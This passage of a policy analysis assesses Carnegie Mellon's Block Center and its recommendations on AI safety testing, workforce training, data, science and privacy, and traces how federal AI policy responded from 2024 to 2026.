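The center also addressed the public. On February 15, Carnegie Mellon University (2024) announced a guide warning voters about false election content made with generative AI. The accompanying web page, Carnegie Mellon University's *The Responsible Voter's Guide to GenAI and Political Campaigning*, advises people to check the source of shocking content and ask candidates how their campaigns use the technology. It also asks readers to send their representatives a prepared letter supporting "stronger AI regulation".

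The campaign was more openly political than a workshop paper because it asked citizens to pressure legislators. But the page doesn't list a bill, so it would be hard to connect the campaign to anything a legislator later did.

### What became of the advice

NIST published its main guidance on generative AI, the *Generative AI Profile*, in July 2024 as a companion to the AI RMF. Similarities between the profile and the March paper would be weak evidence that the paper influenced it, because NIST's AI safety consortium, which was also supposed to help with the red-teaming guidelines, had more than 200 member organizations that could have suggested the same ideas. A citation of the paper or of Feffer and colleagues' study would be stronger evidence, as would a distinctive item from Heidari's list.

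An April 2024 news item on the website of AIMSEC, a Carnegie Mellon research center that works with NIST, credits its faculty with contributing to NIST's "new guidelines" on red-teaming. The item appeared three months before NIST's deadline and does not identify anything that NIST adopted.

OMB also issued guidance on buying AI after receiving the April 2024 comment. *Federal Guidelines for the Responsible Acquisition of AI*, a summary by the law firm BBK, describes terms that include transparent pricing and limits on anti-competitive conditions. These terms have little to do with the comment's proposals on notifying agencies and letting them opt out, though other parts of the guidance could match more closely.

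President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, ending its instructions to NIST, including those on red-teaming that the March paper was meant to inform. The revocation did not undo the AI RMF, which NIST had published nine months before the order. The administration also revoked the Biden memo on federal agencies' use of AI, as Johnson and colleagues note. This undercut the OMB comment more directly, because several of its proposals referred to sections of that memo.

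The university's relationship with NIST outlasted the order. In September 2024, NIST had awarded Carnegie Mellon $6 million to establish the AI Measurement Science and Engineering Cooperative Research Center (AIMSEC), which develops methods and tools for evaluating AI systems. The Block Center is a "key partner", according to Carnegie Mellon's *Block Center to be Key Partner in New AI Cooperative Research Center*, and Krishnan is AIMSEC's research director. The award is strong evidence that NIST valued Carnegie Mellon's expertise, but it does not show that the agency adopted either workshop's recommendations.

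AIMSEC was still active in late 2026. It released MARS, an open-source environment for testing AI systems, in September, and scheduled a workshop with Microsoft Research for October on evaluating AI agents. That month Krishnan and two colleagues proposed a national network of accredited sites for testing software safely. Verified findings would go to CERT's coordination center and other recipients. AIMSEC still calls itself a joint center with NIST, but its website does not show whether NIST still funds it. Slides from NIST (2026) list Carnegie Mellon among the organizations that have agreements with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models.

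## The 2025 transition memo and the center's work since

The Block Center states its own views most fully in *The United States Government's Role in Harnessing Technology for Future Prosperity*, a memo it wrote for the president and Congress taking office in January 2025. The memo is undated, but it addresses an "incoming administration" and cites a preprint whose web address dates from December 2024, so the center most likely finished it between then and the inauguration on January 20.

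Eight affiliated professors, including Krishnan, Tom Mitchell and Sarah Fox (one of the hotel researchers), provided research and content for the memo, working with five staff members and other contributors. The memo doesn't list who wrote which part. But the center issues the recommendations in its own name (those on energy jointly with Carnegie Mellon's Scott Institute for Energy Innovation), so they are an institutional position, unlike Forlizzi's and Ghani's testimony.

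### Science, healthcare, education and energy

Outside safety and work, the center's main proposals were:

- **Science:** Expand the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data. Fund common data standards, a "GitHub" for scientific datasets, and robotic laboratories that scientists can use over the internet. Grants to work out how AI could speed up a field should go to teams from many institutions, because the biggest advances will probably come from combining their data.
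- **Healthcare:** Pay health systems to use AI to improve access, costs and administration. Encourage secure platforms where institutions can pool data for training AI, with federated learning (training one model across several sites) to protect patients' privacy. Keep clinicians involved in decisions.
- **Education:** Write guidelines by age, with supervised use for younger children and more independent use for teenagers. Make vendors disclose how they handle student data. An "Office for AI in Higher Education" would monitor universities, though the center doesn't explain who would run it.
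- **Energy:** Make data centers report emissions based on where they draw power, and rely less on the certificates that companies buy to claim carbon neutrality. Modernize the grid and support nuclear power.

The memo shows some signs of haste. The goal in its summary is to eliminate deaths from preventable and treatable causes, but the goal in its healthcare section is to halve them, and neither has a deadline. The reference list also omits several works that the text cites, including the sources for the claim that AI could make vaccine development ten times cheaper and faster and for the estimate that training GPT-3 produced about 500 metric tons of greenhouse gases.

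### Safety: who would test what

The center's main safety proposal was to make evaluation mandatory for high-risk uses of AI, such as healthcare and law enforcement. These systems would need certification, frequent testing and real-time monitoring, while lower-risk systems would get periodic checks. Krishnan had already asked the Senate in 2023 to require validation reports for high-stakes systems, but the memo went further by proposing that government agencies assess the systems.

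The center wanted existing agencies, rather than a new AI regulator, to rate AI models across industries for fairness, robustness, security and compliance with ethical standards. It named NIST and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer finance law, as examples. Using existing agencies would save time, and they already know their fields. But neither example is well suited to the job. NIST has no power to keep a product off the market, and the CFPB's enforcement powers don't extend to hospitals or police departments. The Food and Drug Administration, which already reviews some medical software, would be a more natural choice for healthcare, but the memo doesn't mention it.

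Transparency would be tiered, with different information for users, regulators and auditors. In a hospital, for example, a patient might learn that software had helped set her treatment, a regulator might see how accurate it was for different groups, and an auditor might read logs of its recommendations and the staff's actions. This is more useful than a single disclosure, which would probably be too technical for the patient and too vague for the auditor.

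The center would also assign liability according to each party's control over the system. If hospital software missed a dangerous infection, the developer might be liable for a flaw in the model, the hospital for setting the alarm threshold too high, and the doctor for ignoring an alarm. This gives each party a reason to fix what it can. But the people with formal control often aren't the ones with the relevant knowledge. A doctor may be free to overrule the software but unable to tell when it is wrong, and a study of city purchasing seed-funded by the center found that vendors withheld basic performance data from buyers. A workable rule would have to count access to information as part of control. In the healthcare section, the center asks regulators to clarify who is responsible when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong, but it doesn't propose an answer.

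In the same section, the center calls for a "non-prescriptive" approach to regulation. Despite the apparent conflict, this can be compatible with mandatory testing if regulators require certain results and leave the methods open. They could require developers to evaluate a model on diverse populations, monitor it after deployment and plan for changes in the data, all of which the center recommends, without dictating how they build it.

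The standardized ratings are harder to reconcile with this approach. Buyers can use ratings to compare products only if the products undergo much the same test, and someone has to prescribe that test. The center also doesn't specify how large an update would trigger a new evaluation, though that threshold would determine much of the cost for software that changes every few months.

### Work: a "GI Bill" for AI

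Like the original law for veterans, the center's version would pay for education. It would teach workers to use AI tools, ideally without leaving their jobs. Low-income workers would get free or more heavily subsidized training, and employers would get subsidies and tax incentives for training their staff. The center modeled its proposal on a partnership in Singapore between the government's SkillsFuture program and the online education company Coursera, in which workers earn short credentials with public support.

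Three other proposals would support this program:

- **Job data:** LinkedIn, Indeed and the payroll company ADP have frequently updated information on résumés, job openings and pay. The Labor Department and colleges have records of their own. The center wanted the White House to bring these groups together, along with workers and local governments, to plan a way to monitor AI's effects on jobs and skills.
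- **Apprenticeships:** Workers would divide their time between learning and paid work, as in Germany's dual education system, and governments could offer companies grants or tax breaks to take part.
- **A White House task force:** It would design a program to help workers move into new jobs, find existing programs worth copying, and share them with community colleges, trade schools, unions and technology companies.

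Combining the data is a strong idea because the sources can fill each other's gaps. Payroll records show what people earn but little about their skills. Résumés list skills, but many workers don't post one. However, the center proposed only a meeting to discuss the system, and didn't explain why companies would hand over commercially valuable data or what would protect the workers in it.

The center did not estimate the cost of any of its proposals. For the proposed GI Bill, that leaves open the most important choice, which is who would qualify. The memo cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could affect as many as 60% of jobs in advanced economies. Covering everyone in those jobs would cost far more than covering only people who had been laid off. Even a $5,000 grant for one million workers would cost $5 billion. Some of the money spent on tax incentives would also reward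 companies for training they would have provided anyway.

The center also acknowledged that people who lose their jobs will need income support, but the task force's assignment covers only skills. Without that support, a laid-off worker with rent to pay may not be able to finish even a free course.

The memo only partly addresses the finding from the center's 2024 conference that a person's first job after training often matters more than the training itself. Apprenticeships address it well because they come with a job, but people can complete online courses and short credentials and still find no employer who values them. The center could have tied the GI Bill money to trainees' later employment and pay but didn't propose this.

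### The disavowed study

The center twice cited *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024), a study that MIT has since disowned. Toner-Rodgers claimed that a large company had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

On May 16, 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked that the preprint be withdrawn and that the paper be removed from consideration at an economics journal. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in the paper, said nobody should rely on its findings. The center had little chance of knowing this when it wrote the memo, since MIT's review began in early February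 2025.

The citation supports two claims:

- In the science section, it is the only source for the statement that AI might dramatically accelerate research across many fields. That statement now needs other evidence.
- In the safety section, it is one of two "rigorous studies" behind the claim that AI can greatly increase productivity and change how people work, learn and innovate. The other study, by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, tested AI on writing tasks, so it still supports the claim about productivity but offers little support for the one about innovation.

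The memo doesn't repeat any of the paper's figures, and none of its recommendations depends on them. Scientists would benefit from common data standards whether or not AI had helped one company's laboratory find 44% more materials.

### What Washington did next

The White House (2025) released its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan matches the memo most closely on job data. It directed the Labor Department to create an AI Workforce Research Hub to lead a continuing federal effort to study AI's effects on workers. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, which the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) published on December 10, described the hub's launch as still pending. The plan also supported research on evaluating AI and investment in automated laboratories, both of which the center had recommended.

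On safety, the plan differed from the center's recommendations. It aimed to remove regulations that slow AI development and did not propose mandatory evaluation of high-risk uses. It called for AI systems "free from ideological bias", while the center wanted agencies to rate systems for fairness. It also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI RMF, the framework on which the center had based much of its earlier federal work.

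The similarities are poor evidence that the center influenced the plan. A draft report by the NAIAC (2025), a federal committee that advises the president on AI, was already circulating in January 2025. It listed ten priorities for the new administration, and the first three were the workforce, AI literacy and education. The center's *Events* page, which presents its policy work, doesn't name anyone in government who used the memo.

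Federal interest in testing AI grew in 2026. In May, Fortune (2026) described the administration as embracing oversight policies it had once rejected. The administration had just chosen Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, to lead NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A Commerce Department spokesperson said Fall would help the US lead the world in evaluating frontier models, the most advanced AI systems.

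This resembles the center's call for a national capability to evaluate AI, but the center wanted mandatory tests of particular uses. A model could pass a government test for dangerous capabilities and still make wrong predictions about patients at a rural hospital, where the records are sparser than its training data.

Binding rules made less progress. The White House sent Congress a framework for national AI legislation in the spring, but a week later Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that lawmakers had no plan for passing it. On September 29, President Trump and leading AI executives signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

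Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner are two of the four co-chairs of a task force on AI and the workforce, though it isn't the White House body that the center had requested. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) lists Mitchell and Erik Brynjolfsson, a member of the center's advisory board, among the task force's members. Their membership gives people close to the center a direct way to reach both senators, but it doesn't show that either senator adopted the memo's proposals.

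### Measuring AI's effects on jobs

The center has since started working on the data problem with private money. The Sloan Foundation (2025) gave Carnegie Mellon $1,635,867 for a study of AI and labor markets, led by Christophe Combemale of Carnegie Mellon and Martin Fleming of MIT FutureTech, a research group. In its announcement, the Block Center also named as partners the University of Pittsburgh, Northeastern University, the University of Virginia, the California Policy Lab and the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation. Pitt joined on June 20, 2025, according to Pittwire's *Pitt joined a multi-institutional team researching the impact of AI* (2025). The project has four parts:

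| Part | What the researchers will do |
|---|---|
| Adoption | Use job postings and company data to study how AI changes business processes, jobs and required skills |
| Transition | Use 20 years of California unemployment insurance records to study employment, wages and the effects of policies such as job training |
| Geography | Build an "Observatory of US Job Disruption" that displays unemployment risk by county, occupation and industry |
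| Talent | Test whether data from employers, collected through a Chamber Foundation platform called JEDx, improve estimates of AI's effects and identify skill shortages |

The transition research could be especially useful for judging a GI Bill for AI, because researchers can use long-term records to compare how people fared after training with how similar people fared without it. California is only one state, however, and its employers may have adopted AI earlier than those elsewhere.

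Combemale argues that backward-looking studies may be too slow to keep up with AI, so the observatory's team wants forward-looking measures. A forecast of unemployment risk is useful only if it predicts where people lose their jobs, so the team will need to publish its predictions and check them later. Even accurate predictions won't show that AI caused the losses, because a county can also lose office jobs when interest rates are high or a large employer leaves.

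The partners include the charitable arm of the country's largest business lobby but no union, which is surprising given the center's history with the AFL-CIO. Employers' data can show that a company has hired fewer clerks, but they are less likely to show problems like the extra walking and unrecorded work that the hotel housekeepers reported. The project is planned to last two years, so its main results may not appear until 2027.

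### The Tech Policy Forums

Under Kirsten Martin, the center began a series of forums on technology policy, starting with privacy. The only available date for the privacy forum, March 2026, comes from Captain Compliance's *Privacy Regulation in the Age of AI*, a post on a compliance company's blog. The findings page lists these panelists:

| Topic | Panelists |
|---|---|
| What online privacy is and why it is so unregulated | Alessandro Acquisti (MIT), Julie Cohen (Georgetown), Lorrie Cranor (Carnegie Mellon) |
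| Why consent doesn't work | Antonio Rangel (Caltech), Florian Schaub (Michigan), Lior Strahilevitz (Chicago) |
| How to identify and measure violations | Serge Egelman (Berkeley), Norman Sadeh (Carnegie Mellon), Christo Wilson (Northeastern) |
| Privacy harms and companies' responsibility | Laura Brandimarte (Arizona), Jonathan Kanter (Carnegie Mellon), Paul Ohm (Georgetown) |

The program in the Block Center's *Tech Policy Forum* differs slightly, listing only Schaub and Sadeh as panelists on measuring violations. Kanter previously ran the Justice Department's antitrust division.

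The forum's case against incremental reform starts from the premise that consent doesn't work. Companies ask people to agree to privacy policies that few read or understand, and design their websites to encourage agreement. Clearer notices or extra settings would still leave each person to deal with hundreds of companies. AI makes this harder, because a system acting on someone's behalf can collect data, draw inferences and make decisions without asking each time. The Block Center therefore argues that the law should put responsibility on institutions and give people protections they can't sign away.

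Besides the fiduciary duty and the impact assessments, the recommendations included:

- limits on how much data companies collect, what sensitive facts they infer, and whether they can reuse data for another purpose;
- a ban on designs that manipulate users' decisions;
- a broader legal definition of harm that covers manipulation, lost autonomy and biased inferences, with standard ways to measure it;
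- limits on AI systems' decisions about personal data without the user's oversight.

The argument against relying on consent is strong, but the claim that incremental reform can't work is less certain, because a legislature could adopt most of these measures one at a time. A ban on manipulative design would help people even if Congress never made any company a fiduciary. The forum also concluded that researchers have not adequately measured privacy harms, which makes it hard to know how much each measure would achieve or which should come first.

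Congress still had not passed a general privacy law when House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act in April. In Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the SECURE Data Act* (2026), Eric Null of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the bill had significant structural weaknesses and would override stronger state protections. For the forum's participants, a weak national law could be worse than none if it replaced better state laws.

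The center scheduled its second forum, on recommendation algorithms, for September 29, 2026, in Washington. The program in the center's *Tech Policy Forum* (2026) has panels on political discourse, competition between platforms, and young users. Ananya Sen, a Heinz College professor, led the planning. Speakers on the political discourse panel included Ceren Budak of Michigan and Yphtach Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania. On October 9, the center's forums page still had an invitation to register and no findings from the event.

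The forum's focus on recommendation algorithms marks a change from the transition memo, which used recommendation engines as its example of lower-risk systems that need only periodic evaluation. The forum's program calls these algorithms "one of the most consequential technologies facing policymakers today". Both descriptions can be true, since one bad recommendation usually does little damage but billions of them can affect elections, markets and children. A risk system based only on individual decisions would miss harms that build up across many users, and the memo doesn't explain how regulators should count them.

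The center also chose eleven professors for a new Public Engagement Fellowship, a year-long program in which they work with editors to write about their research for general readers.

One research project the center is funding for 2026–27 could lead to more specific advice. Fox and Costa Samaras, who both contributed to the transition memo, are studying with Emma Strubell how Pennsylvania communities can influence the construction of data centers and related energy systems. According to *Block Announces 2026-2027 Seed Fund Projects and Fellows*, they will consult residents, officials and labor groups and produce a toolkit with model ordinances and standards for community benefits. A town council could adopt one of those ordinances without waiting for Congress, and anyone could compare the adopted text with the center's model.
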